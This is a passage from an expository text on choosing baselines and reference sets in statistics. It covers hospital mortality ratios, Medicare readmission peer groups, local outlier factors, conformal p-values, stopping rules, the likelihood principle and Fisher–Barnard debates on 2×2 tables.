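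| Overall death rate | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 82 |
| Observed deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.00 | 0.79 |

To allow for this, an analyst calculates how many patients would have died if each had faced the standard risk for patients of that kind. Suppose the standard death rates are 1% for low-risk patients and 10% for high-risk ones. The expected number of deaths for A is 900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.10 = 19, and for B it is 200 × 0.01 + 800 × 0.10 = 82. B had 65 deaths, about a fifth fewer than expected. Its patients did better than A's in both risk groups, and its overall rate is higher only because most of its patients are high-risk.

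Real calculations use many more categories. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes the Dutch version. It uses data from about four million admissions and a separate model for each of 50 diagnosis groups. Each model estimates a patient's risk of dying from age, sex, other illnesses, the urgency of the admission and several other factors. In 2009 the ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals ranged from 0.68 to 1.32. Seven hospitals had significantly more deaths than expected, and fifteen had significantly fewer.

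The ratio compares a hospital with an average hospital that treats the same patients. Hospitals with different patients have different baselines, so ranking them by their ratios can mislead. Pouw and colleagues give an example of two hospitals that each treat 5,000 patients and provide identical care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the national rates are 6% and 2%. The first hospital has 1,000 urgent patients and 190 deaths, where 140 would be expected at the national rates, so its ratio is 1.36. The second has 4,000 urgent patients and 160 deaths, where 260 would be expected, so its ratio is 0.62. The second hospital looks more than twice as good, although any given patient would be equally likely to survive in either.

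An analyst can avoid this by applying each hospital's own death rates to one shared set of patients, which gives the two hospitals identical results. But the method only works if every hospital treats enough patients of every kind. If a hospital has treated only five patients of some kind and none died, its death rate for them is 0%, which is unreliable. With many categories, most hospitals would have no patients in some of them, so health authorities use the ratios of observed to expected deaths instead.

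The problem may be small in practice. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the Dutch ratios as if every hospital had the average share of urgent patients, the ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and the same seven hospitals still had significantly more deaths than expected. But hospitals differ in many ways besides urgency, and the researchers varied only one characteristic at a time.

### Four verdicts on the same hospitals

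The expected number of deaths also depends on the method used to calculate it. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (2010) compared the methods of four companies, which the state of Massachusetts had given the same records of 2,528,624 hospital stays. The methods excluded different patients, so one covered 95% of the stays and another only 28%. Two of them covered much sicker patients, whose death rates were 4.0% and 5.9%, compared with 2.1% for the whole state.

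In one study, 12 of the 28 hospitals that had more deaths than expected in 2006 by one method had fewer than expected by at least one other method. The study's lead author, the surgeon David Shahian, called such differences troubling in the Harvard Gazette article *Mixed messages* (2010).

Some of the disagreement could be legitimate. A hospital may treat heart attacks well and pneumonia badly, so a method that leaves out pneumonia patients might correctly give it a better rating. But the companies also disagreed about individual patients. For any two methods, the correlation between the risks of death they gave the same patients was between 0.46 and 0.70, where 1 would mean the risks rose and fell together perfectly.

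The study can't show which method was best without independent evidence of which hospitals gave poor care. It raises the possibility that a hospital's overall death rate has little to do with the quality of its care. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) later judged such rates problematic for public reporting. They suggested, as one alternative, reporting deaths only for conditions where the link with quality is clear.

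### Risks that begin in the hospital

The expected number of deaths depends on which facts about a patient the analyst counts as risk. Suppose hospital A's 100 high-risk patients were low-risk when they arrived and became high-risk because they caught an infection from staff who had not washed their hands. Based on the patients' condition at arrival, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A had 19 deaths, so its ratio is 1.90. If the analyst treats infection as a characteristic of the patients, the expected number goes back to 19 and the ratio to 1.00. The ratio then hides the harm because the infections raise the observed and expected deaths together.

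Many hospital records list a patient's diagnoses without showing which ones the patient had on arrival. California's records do show this, and *Impact of the present-on-admission indicator on hospital quality measurement* (2008) used 2.07 million admissions there to rate hospitals separately for several conditions and operations. It rated them once counting every diagnosis as part of the patient's risk, and again counting only those present on arrival. Of the hospitals rated good when every diagnosis counted, between 27% (for stroke) and 94% (for heart bypass surgery) lost that rating when only diagnoses present on arrival counted. Of the hospitals rated poor on diagnoses present on arrival, between 25% and 76% had been rated average when every diagnosis counted.

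A baseline that predicts deaths more accurately can therefore be worse for judging hospitals. Dalton, Glance and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Present-on-admission Indicators on Risk-adjusted Hospital Mortality Measurement*, built models of both kinds from 24 million Californian hospital stays. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model that ignored timing gave the higher risk to the one who died 98.1% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the model that used only what was known before the main treatment. The gap makes sense, since a complication is a strong sign that a patient is in danger. But Dalton and colleagues recommend the less accurate model, because a hospital should not get credit for dangers it may have created. For 11% of hospitals, the choice of model changed the ratio by more than a fifth.

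Leaving out too much causes the opposite error. When adjusting death rates, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, ignores a diagnosis that appears only in the records of the current stay if it could be a complication. Some patients had those illnesses when they arrived, so a hospital that admits many such patients looks worse than it is. In *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims to Inform Hospital Quality Measure Risk*, Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) measured what would change if Medicare used hospitals' notes on which conditions patients had on arrival. They divided hospitals into fifths by their adjusted death rates after heart attacks. Among the 2,352 hospitals that were not small rural ones, 26% moved up or down by one fifth, and 13 moved by two.

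Those notes come from the hospitals being assessed, which benefit if they record a complication as a condition the patient already had on arrival. Triche and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate. They cite two comparisons of such notes with medical records. In the American one, the notes were consistent for 74% of records, and in the Australian one, experts agreed with 93% of the notes.

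### Hospitals among their peers

Medicare also cuts its payments to a hospital by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days of going home. Until 2018 it judged every hospital against the same national standard. It now sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and compares each hospital with the median of its group.

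McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, applied both rules to the same readmissions at 3,173 hospitals.

| Hospitals with a penalty | National standard | Median of similar hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The 634 with the most low-income patients | 581 (92%) | 492 (78%) |
| The other 2,539 | 1,928 (76%) | 1,889 (74%) |

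Changing the comparison group removed the penalty from 217 hospitals and imposed one on 89 others. Most hospitals pay a penalty under either rule, because readmissions for any one of several conditions can trigger it, and about half of the hospitals in a group will always be above the group's median for each condition.

The choice between the rules resembles the dispute over lung norms. If low-income patients return more often because they are sicker or have nobody to look after them at home, a national standard penalizes hospitals for admitting them. If they return because the hospitals that serve them give worse care, comparing those hospitals only with each other hides the worse care. McCarthy and colleagues regard the new distribution as fairer and point out that penalties take money from hospitals whose patients have the greatest needs. This loss of money is a good reason to be careful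 with penalties, but it doesn't show which comparison measures the quality of care more accurately.

Grouping hospitals by one characteristic also leaves other differences in place. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) examines patients who are missing from the baseline. Medicare calculates the penalties from patients in its traditional programme, but by 2025, 54% of members had chosen private Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage members tend to be healthier, even compared with people who have the same recorded illnesses. Where many have switched, the patients left in the traditional programme are sicker than their records suggest, so the local hospitals appear to have too many readmissions.

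Chopra and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would move about $297 million a year in penalties from some hospitals to others, more than half of the total. Without the peer groups, the figure is $284 million, so grouping hospitals by their share of low-income patients does little to solve the problem. The estimate assumes that the link between private plans and readmissions reflects hidden illness. The researchers adjusted for hospital size, local poverty and other factors, but if hospitals in areas where private plans are common also give worse care, some of the penalties the correction would remove are deserved.

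### Comparison with the nearest neighbours

Medicare's groups have fixed boundaries, so hospitals just below and just above a boundary have different baselines. An alternative is to give each case its own comparison group of the cases most similar to it. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced a widely used method of this kind, the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours.

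The analyst first chooses a number k and finds the k nearest neighbours of every case. The distance from a case to the furthest of these is its k-distance. The next step is to calculate an adjusted distance from a case p to each neighbour o:

reach(p, o) = the larger of the k-distance of o and the actual distance from p to o

This adjustment prevents tiny gaps between close neighbours from having a large effect. The density around p is then

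density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the neighbours of p)

and the local outlier factor is

LOF(p) = (average density of the neighbours of p) / density(p)

A factor near 1 means that p lies in about as crowded a spot as its neighbours, while a factor well above 1 means that p is more isolated than they are.

Suppose a bank card has been used for eleven payments, of £1, £2, £3, £4, £5, £10, £40, £50, £60, £70 and £80. The £10 payment looks ordinary against all the data, since it is only about 0.65 standard deviations below the average of £29.55, but it stands out from its nearest neighbours. With k = 2, these are the £5 and £4 payments, at adjusted distances of 5 and 6, which average 5.5. Each of those payments has an average adjusted distance of 1.5 to its own two nearest neighbours. The factor for the £10 payment is therefore 5.5 / 1.5 = 3.67, while no other payment scores above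 1.25.

A rule that uses the same distance everywhere could not single out the £10 payment. The payment closest to it is £5 away, but the five large payments are £10 apart, so any rule strict enough to flag the £10 payment would flag all five large ones too. Breunig and colleagues make the same argument with 502 points, of which 400 form a loose cluster and 100 a tight one. One of the remaining two lies just outside the tight cluster, and no single distance picks it out without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

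The verdict still depends on the number of neighbours. Here are the factors for the eleven payments with two neighbours and with five.

| Payments | Factor with k = 2 | Factor with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 to £5 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.08 |
| £10 | 3.67 | 0.95 |
| £40 to £80 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 2.29 to 2.84 |

With five neighbours, the £10 payment no longer stands out and all the large payments do. Each of the five small payments has only four others near it, so its fifth neighbour is the £10 payment, and the six form a single group. Each large payment also has only four others near it, so its fifth neighbour has to come from that group, and it looks isolated by comparison.

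Breunig and colleagues found the same kind of change in a data set with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the smallest cluster were strong outliers for values of k between 10 and 35, those in the middle cluster became outliers at 45, and those in the largest never did. They say it depends on the application whether 35 similar cases are a normal group or outliers. They advise using at least 10 neighbours, because with fewer, chance gaps can produce high factors even in evenly spread data. They also recommend trying a range of values for k and ranking each case by its highest factor. This removes the need to pick one value, but it favours finding outliers, since a case can rank highly by looking isolated at only one value.

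The method can find people who are unusual for their role. Breunig and colleagues applied it to 375 players in the top German football league in 1998/99, using games played, goals per game and position. Hans-Jörg Butt, who scored seven goals, had the third-highest factor. The average was 1.9 goals with a standard deviation of 3.0, so his z-score among all players was about 1.7, which is high but not extraordinary. But Butt was a goalkeeper who took his team's penalties, and no other goalkeeper scored at all.

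Local comparison replaces the choice of a group with a choice of what makes two cases similar. Butt stood out because the researchers had included position among the measures. Without it, his neighbours would have been players with similar numbers of games and goals, most of them probably midfielders and forwards, and he might have looked ordinary. The researchers also had to assign each position a number, and those numbers determined how far apart a goalkeeper and a defender were.

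### Comparison with cases presumed normal

A local outlier factor of 3.67 is high, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary payment would score that high. A bank can find out by collecting payments that it believes are legitimate and scoring them too. The conformal p-value converts the comparison into a probability:

p = (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high) / (1 + number of reference cases)

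If a new payment scores above all 99 payments in a reference set, its p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. Any score works as long as higher values mean more unusual cases and the analyst develops the scoring method on separate data.

This reasoning assumes only that an ordinary new case is exchangeable with the reference cases, meaning that it is as likely as any of them to have any given rank. Among 100 exchangeable payments, each has a 1 in 100 chance of the highest score, so an ordinary payment gets a p-value of 0.01 only 1% of the time. The scores don't have to follow a normal curve, as they do when a z-score is converted to a percentile. But the size of the reference set limits how low a p-value can be, so with 19 reference cases it can't be below 0.05, however strange the new case is.

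Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this guarantee is an average over all the reference sets an analyst might have collected. A bank that flags payments with p-values of 0.05 or less will raise false alarms for 5% of legitimate payments on average. But a bank usually uses one reference set repeatedly, and with 99 reference cases, the rate for a particular bank could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. If its 99 payments happen to include few unusual ones, it will keep raising too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that is valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers. With either p-value, a bank that checks a million payments still faces the separate problem of getting thousands of small p-values by chance.

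### Outliers in the reference set

Reference sets are rarely perfectly clean. Suppose the bank's set contains five undetected frauds besides the 99 legitimate payments, and all five score higher than the new payment. The p-value is now (1 + 5)/(1 + 104) = 6/105, or about 0.057, so the payment is no longer flagged at a cutoff of 0.05.

The main result of *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) is that hidden outliers in the reference data usually make the test too cautious. As long as these outliers tend to score higher than normal cases, they push p-values up. The test then raises fewer false alarms than its cutoff allows, but it also misses more real outliers. If the hidden outliers score low, for example because fraudsters have learned to imitate ordinary customers, the test can raise more false alarms than its cutoff allows.

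Deleting every suspicious case from the reference set overcorrects. Some normal cases are unusual, and without them in the set, the next unusual but normal case looks like an outlier. If 100 reference payments are all legitimate and the five with the highest scores are deleted, a new payment that scores above the remaining 95 gets a p-value of 1/96, or about 0.01. But a legitimate payment will score that high about 6% of the time, because it only has to rank among the top six of the 101 original and new payments.

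Bashari and colleagues tested a compromise in which a person checks the 50 highest-scoring reference cases and deletes only the confirmed outliers. In one experiment, the normal cases were photographs from one collection, and the outliers came from six others, such as handwritten digits and textures. The cutoff should have falsely flagged 1% of normal images.

| Outliers in the reference set | False alarms if they stay | False alarms after deleting the highest scores | False alarms after deleting only confirmed outliers |
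|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

In the last row, the rate in the third column is more than three times the intended rate, although the researchers deleted exactly as many cases as there were outliers. Some of the deleted cases must have been normal. In the same row, a perfectly clean reference set would have caught 1.96 times as many outliers as the contaminated one, and checking the top 50 caught 1.79 times as many.

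Checking 50 cases at random and keeping only the normal ones took the same effort but worked much worse than using a large reference set with a few errors. A set that small cannot produce a p-value below about 0.02, so it detected nothing at a cutoff of 0.01.

### A reference set from somewhere else

A contaminated reference set is often less dangerous than one that differs from the new cases for reasons unrelated to the anomaly. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) studies this problem in particle physics, where physicists search for a new particle by looking for an excess of collisions around one mass. They take their reference cases from collisions at neighbouring masses, where the particle should not appear.

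Some signal can leak into the neighbouring region, but this mostly makes the search less sensitive. In a simulation where 5% of the reference cases were really signal, only about 0.9% of ordinary collisions had p-values of 0.05 or less. The problem is worse if ordinary collisions look different at different masses. On a public data set for testing such searches, a program trained to spot unusual collisions had learned to use features that vary with mass. Ordinary collisions in the region of interest therefore scored higher than the reference ones, and the physicists could have announced an excess of about 46 standard deviations where there was nothing new, when the usual standard for a discovery is five.

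Araz and Spannowsky correct this by giving more weight to the reference cases that most resemble the new ones. In a simulation where the difference between the regions was known exactly, weighting lowered the share of p-values at or below 0.05 from about 10% to about 4.5%. With real data, an analyst has to estimate the weights, and in doing so can mistake part of a genuine signal for an ordinary difference between regions.

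Another remedy is to calibrate each group of cases separately, much as Medicare now compares similar hospitals. Araz and Spannowsky simulated six ranges of mass in which the scores of ordinary cases rose steadily with mass. With a pooled reference set, the p-values were correct overall, but they averaged 0.66 in the lowest range and 0.33 in the highest, instead of 0.5. Ordinary cases in the highest range therefore looked suspicious, and real outliers in the lowest were harder to find. Separate reference sets brought the average to 0.5 in every range, but left fewer reference cases for each, which raises the smallest possible p-value. The analyst has to fix the groups in advance, because drawing them around an apparent excess would invalidate the result.

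Reference cases are a safer baseline than a poor theoretical model. In another simulation with no signal, Araz and Spannowsky compared collision counts with a model whose expected count was 10% too low. About a quarter of the counts looked like an excess at the 5% level. When they compared the counts with a reference set instead, 5% did, because that calculation did not use the model.

A comparison with reference cases can only show that a new case differs from them. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) contrasts this with testing whether a model is right, which is often what a risk manager wants to know. Suppose a bank's model of its losses is wrong in the same way for last year's data and this year's. This year's losses will then resemble last year's, and a conformal test that uses last year as the reference will not detect the model's error.

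## Outcomes that did not happen

A bank that compares a new payment with 99 earlier ones can look up every case in its reference set. In most statistical tests, however, the researcher calculates the p-value over a reference set of possible outcomes, nearly all of which never happened. The possible outcomes depend on the design of the experiment, so two researchers can get different p-values from identical data.

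### The lady tasting tea

A lady claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher's plan for testing her appears in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a chapter from a book he first published in 1935. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four in each way, and serves them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each kind and must pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right, and a perfect result has a p-value of about 0.014.

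Suppose she picks three of the right cups and one wrong one. Of the 70 possible choices, 16 have exactly three right. Fisher also counted the one perfect choice, although she did not make it, so the p-value is 17/70, or about 0.24. To explain why, he imagined the numbers reversed, with one way to get three right and 16 ways to get all four. Getting three right would then be rare, but it would not be a sign of skill, because guessers would often do better.

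If the experimenter chose the order at random, a lady who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four cups, even if she prefers thick cups or sweet ones. The figure comes from the 70 orders the experimenter could have drawn for the same eight cups. If the milk-first cups all contained sugar and the others had none, she would probably group the sweet cups together and get a perfect score half the time by luck.

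Fisher considered tossing a coin for each cup instead. Eight tosses can produce 256 patterns, so the chance of naming every cup correctly by luck falls to 1/256, or about 0.004. One mistake would still give a significant result, with a p-value of 9/256, or about 0.035. Fisher preferred four cups of each kind because the coins would occasionally make all the cups alike, which would bewilder the lady and leave her nothing to compare.

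Suppose the coins happen to produce four cups of each kind, and the lady names them all correctly. The p-value is 1/256 if the calculation covers every pattern the coins could have produced. If it covers only the patterns with four cups of each kind, the p-value is 1/70, as in Fisher's original plan. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) classifies the narrower calculation as conditional inference, which calculates probabilities only over outcomes that share specified features with the observed data. The two p-values differ only by a factor of 70/256, the probability that the coins produce four cups of each kind: 70/256 × 1/70 = 1/256.

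### Nine heads and three tails

A design also includes a rule for when to stop. The University of Bristol has an exercise about a Dr Bloggs, who tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. He suspects that the coin favours heads. If he planned twelve tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives nine or more heads in twelve:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4096 = 0.073

This vexes Dr Bloggs, who needs a value below 0.05 to publish. But he had in fact planned to toss until the third tail. Under that plan, a result at least as extreme means nine or more heads before the third tail, which happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails:

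(1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 0.033

He can now publish, although not one toss has changed. The next table shows where the difference comes from.

| Chance with a fair coin | Twelve tosses planned | Tossing until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Nine heads and three tails | 220/4096 | 55/4096 |
| More extreme results | 79/4096 | 79/4096 |
| P-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |

The exact sequence that Dr Bloggs tossed has a probability of 1/4096 under either plan. If he planned twelve tosses, the test counts all 220 sequences with nine heads and three tails as the same result. If he planned to stop at the third tail, the last toss must be a tail, which leaves only 55 of them. The other 165 did not happen, and they could have happened only if he had planned twelve tosses.

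### The likelihood principle

Many statisticians think that Dr Bloggs's intentions should not matter. The probability of his data, if the coin lands heads with probability θ, is

220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for twelve planned tosses

55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for tossing until the third tail

This is called the likelihood when it is treated as a function of θ. The numbers 220 and 55 do not involve θ, so they cancel when we compare two hypotheses about the coin. For example, the data are 4.8 times as probable if the chance of heads is 75% as if the coin is fair, whichever plan he followed.

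*The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter that uses this coin example, defines the principle as the claim that the likelihood function contains all the relevant information from an experiment. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that it follows from two simpler principles. Anyone who accepts it must treat the two coin experiments as equally strong evidence, and so cannot use the p-value to measure that strength. Bayesians start with a prior probability for each hypothesis and update it using the data. They satisfy the principle automatically because the data affect their conclusions only through the likelihood.

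The British statistician George Barnard argued in the 1940s that the stopping rule was irrelevant. As the American statistician Leonard Savage recalled it, Barnard's reasoning was that the people who judge an experiment can't see the experimenter's intentions. Savage thought the idea a scandal when he heard it from Barnard in 1952, but in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he said he could hardly believe that anyone resisted it.

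### Sampling until a result appears

Peter Armitage, a specialist in medical trials, did resist it in that discussion. He accepted that likelihoods do not depend on the stopping rule, but counted this against them. He said that if a man deliberately stops when his data are far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher runs a test after each new batch of patients and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one test, about 19% with ten, and about 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) that the stopping rule is more than a private intention, because it changes how often the method leads to error. A researcher who states the rule in advance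 can correct for it. For example, a trial that will test its data five times can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by using a cutoff of about 0.016 each time.

Savage replied that nobody can be sure of misleading a Bayesian this way. Suppose an urn contains either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone wants to convince you that it is mostly red, so they keep drawing a ball and putting it back until the likelihood ratio favours mostly red by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black one divides it by 3, so they need to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that they ever succeed, even with unlimited draws, is (1/3)³, or 1/27. More generally, the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 for a false hypothesis over the true one is at most one in ten.

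The urn has only two possible contents, whereas Armitage was thinking of an average that could take any value. Savage conceded that if the true average is very slightly below zero, a determined researcher is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is above zero. He did not think this mattered, because that Bayesian was confident from the start that the average was not so close to zero.

A Bayesian can also give some prior probability to the average being exactly zero. Suppose the rest of the prior is a normal curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as a single measurement. A p-value of 0.05 after ten measurements then favours a nonzero average by about 1.7 to 1, while the same p-value after 10,000 measurements favours an average of zero by about 15 to 1. A researcher who samples for a very long time to reach 0.05 therefore ends up with evidence that the average is zero.

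David Cox, another British statistician in the discussion, objected that the prior had partly determined the result. After so many measurements, only tiny real effects could still fit the data, and the Bayesian had treated tiny effects as improbable from the start. Cox thought the Bayesian analysis answered a different question from whether the data are consistent with zero. His objection is a good one where tiny effects are plausible, and a Bayesian who agrees can use a prior that gives them more weight.

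Barnard had by then moved to a position between the two sides. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, but he now thought it mattered when checking a single hypothesis with no specific alternative. He said that if someone vows to keep testing for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at the one-in-ten-thousand level, we should look at how long it took. Success after a very long time would be weak evidence.

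### Three recoveries against none

Barnard also changed his mind about a test he had invented. Suppose three patients take a new drug and all recover, while three others take the old drug and none do. The results form a two-by-two table, with a row for each drug and a column for each outcome.

Fisher's exact test, which biologists also use for lists of genes, treats the number of recoveries as fixed, at three of the six patients. If the drugs are equally good, the three who recovered were as likely as any other three to get the new drug. There are 20 possible groups of three, so the chance that those three got it, which is the p-value, is 1/20, or 0.05.

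*A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (Barnard, 1945) proposed a different calculation. If every patient has the same chance p of recovering, the probability of three recoveries followed by three failures is p³(1 − p)³. Nobody knows p, so Barnard used the value that makes this probability largest, which is one half. The p-value is then 1/64, or about 0.016.

Frank Yates, a colleague of Fisher's, showed how 1/64 and 1/20 are related in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984). When each patient's probability of recovery, p, is one half, the probability that exactly three of the six recover is 20/64. Multiplying this by 1/20, the probability of the observed result given three recoveries, gives 1/64. The dispute is about whether to include the 20/64. Barnard took a repetition of the trial to mean drawing a new sample of three patients for each drug, so any number from none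 to six might recover. Fisher counted only repetitions in which exactly three recovered.

At p = 1/2 there are 64 equally likely outcomes, and in 44 of them the total number of recoveries is not three. None of those 44 has a difference as large as three against none, so including them only makes the observed result look rarer. In two of them, everyone recovers or nobody does, which gives no evidence about which drug is better.

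Yates defended Fisher's approach with a card game. A dealer deals five cards from each of two packs, and players bet on whether the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. The chance is about 5.5%, ignoring the small effect of dealing without replacement. The dealer then shuffles the ten cards together and turns them face up, so the players can see how many are red but not which hand each card came from. The chance is now 10.3% if five are red, 8.3% if three or seven are, 2.4% if four or six are, and zero otherwise. A player who uses this information will win money from one who always relies on 5.5%. Yates concluded that a test should likewise use the probability for the observed total.

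### Why Barnard gave way

*The Meaning of a Significance Level* (Barnard, 1947) contains a modified version of a puzzle about seeds that Fisher had sent Barnard. A statistician wants to know whether a bag holds equal numbers of white and purple chrysanthemum seeds. He plants ten, nine grow, and all nine flowers are white. If the experiment consisted of nine flowers, the chance that they would all be the same colour is 2/512, or 0.39%. If it consisted of ten seeds, any of which might have died, the p-value depends on the survival rate and is at most 0.24%.

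Barnard argued that the right figure depends on what happened to the tenth plant. If the bag contained some dead seeds, a repetition would also include dead seeds, and 0.24% is correct. If the statistician accidentally trod on the plant, he could be more careful next time, so the experiment had nine seeds and 0.39% is correct. If a pest destroyed the plant, the answer depends on whether pests strike at a stable rate. If they might be controlled one day, Barnard preferred to be cautious and use 0.39%, based on imaginary repetitions with better technique. The two figures are close, but the example shows that repeating an experiment is not well defined until someone decides which accidents are part of it.

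In 1949 Barnard announced that, on further reflection, he agreed with Fisher and Yates that only tables with the observed totals should count. He gave a numerical reason in a 1984 comment on Yates's paper. Suppose a useless drug has a 50% recovery rate in both groups, while a good drug raises the rate from 27% to 73%. The chance that exactly three of the six patients recover is 31% for the useless drug and 36% for the good one, so the total is very weak evidence of which drug it is. Once we know that three recovered, the chance that all three took the drug is 5% if it is useless and 42% if it is good. On a logarithmic scale, this second comparison provides almost 14 times as much information as the total does, so Fisher's test loses little information by treating the total as fixed.

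### Choosing a test today

Statisticians still disagree. Fay and Hunsberger (2021) examined the available methods in *Practical valid inferences for the two-sample binomial problem* and found that none has every desirable property, so their recommendations depend on which properties matter most to the researcher.

The main complaint about Fisher's test is that it is too cautious. Suppose two groups of five patients both have a true recovery rate of 50%. A one-sided test with a cutoff of 0.05 should give a false alarm up to 5% of the time, but Fisher's does so only 1.1% of the time, because small tables allow few different p-values. If five of the ten patients recover, the two smallest possible p-values are 0.004 and 0.103, so a cutoff of 0.05 works like a cutoff of 0.004. This also makes the test more likely to miss real effects. With 100 patients in each group, the false-alarm rate rises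 to 3.8%. Yates blamed the fixed cutoff and advised researchers to report the p-value itself.

Tests like Barnard's, which let the total vary, are usually less cautious and better at detecting real effects. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that fixing the total can lose up to 26% of the information. The loss in Barnard's example was about 7% on his logarithmic measure, so the size of the loss depends on the table and the measure used.

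How the data arose also matters when choosing between Fisher's test and Barnard's. In a randomised trial, the patients may be those who were available, and the researchers control only one chance process, the assignment of treatments. Fisher's test relies on that process alone. Barnard's also assumes that each group behaves like a random sample with a constant recovery rate, which is more natural when researchers sample from two large populations.

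Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, prefer not to use the p-value as the main summary. For a table with one success in ten on one treatment and five in ten on the other, they calculated six p-values by common methods, ranging from 0.049 to 0.143. They recommend reporting how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, because this measure is less affected by how few outcomes are possible in a small table.

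### Neyman and Fisher on repetition

The argument over tables reflected a broader disagreement about what the probability in a test refers to. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, who developed a theory of testing with Egon Pearson, took it to be an error rate. In his view, a test at the 5% level is a rule that rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time over repeated use. The reference set is the series of results that the procedure would produce in actual use. The experiments need not be identical, since someone who tests a drug one year and a fertiliser the next can still count how often the rule goes wrong.

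Fisher thought this suited a factory better than a laboratory. In 1955 he complained that Neyman had turned his tests into an "acceptance procedure", the kind of rule buyers use to accept or reject deliveries. A scientist usually has one experiment and wants to know what it shows. Fisher argued that any single sample can belong to many different populations, all of them imaginary, so telling the scientist to imagine repeated sampling from the same population does not settle which population to use. The scientist has to choose a hypothetical population that resembles the actual case in the respects that matter. For the six patients, Fisher chose trials with three recoveries.

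Pearson denied that the theory came from industry and recalled having some of its early ideas on a gate overlooking a plot of blackcurrants. Mayo (2018) emphasises in *Neyman's Performance and Fisher's Fiducial Probability* that the two theories lead to the same tests in many familiar problems, and Fisher himself said that they differed in logic rather than mathematics. In small tables, however, the answer depends on which repetitions are chosen.

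Neyman's view is most natural when a test is actually repeated. Yates discusses a wartime problem in which inspectors fired 12 anti-tank shot from each new batch and 12 standard ones at the same steel plate, and rejected the batch if it did significantly worse. Since they tested batch after batch, they had good reason to care about the long-run error rate. Yates argued that they should still look at the total number of shot that pierced the plate. If nearly all or hardly any did, the test could not detect a bad batch, and he would have recorded "no verdict" and tested again. In his example, inspectors fire five shot of each kind at a plate that a standard shot pierces only one time in three. Even if every shot in the new batch is a dud, 79% of such tests end with no verdict, and inspectors who treat those results as passes will send the duds to the army.

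## Restricting the comparison to cases like the one observed

Yates's advice to disregard any test in which nearly every shot pierced the plate was a form of conditional inference, which raises the reference class problem within statistics. A statistician can compare a result with everything the experiment might have produced or with a narrower group of similar outcomes, just as Venn could place John Smith among men of fifty or among consumptive men of fifty.

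### Two instruments and a coin

Suppose a scientist flips a coin to choose which of two unbiased instruments to use for a single measurement, and knows which one was chosen. The errors of one instrument have a standard deviation of 100 units, and those of the other 1 unit. Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, used an example of this kind to argue for conditional inference, and Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, worked it out with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.

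The obvious method is to take an interval of 1.96 standard deviations of the chosen instrument on either side of the measurement. Fraser compares this with a method that treats the two instruments differently.

| Method | Poor instrument | Good instrument | Average length | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% with each instrument | ±196, covers 95% | ±1.96, covers 95% | 198 | 95% |
| 95% only on average | ±164, covers 90% | ±5, covers nearly 100% | 169 | 95% |

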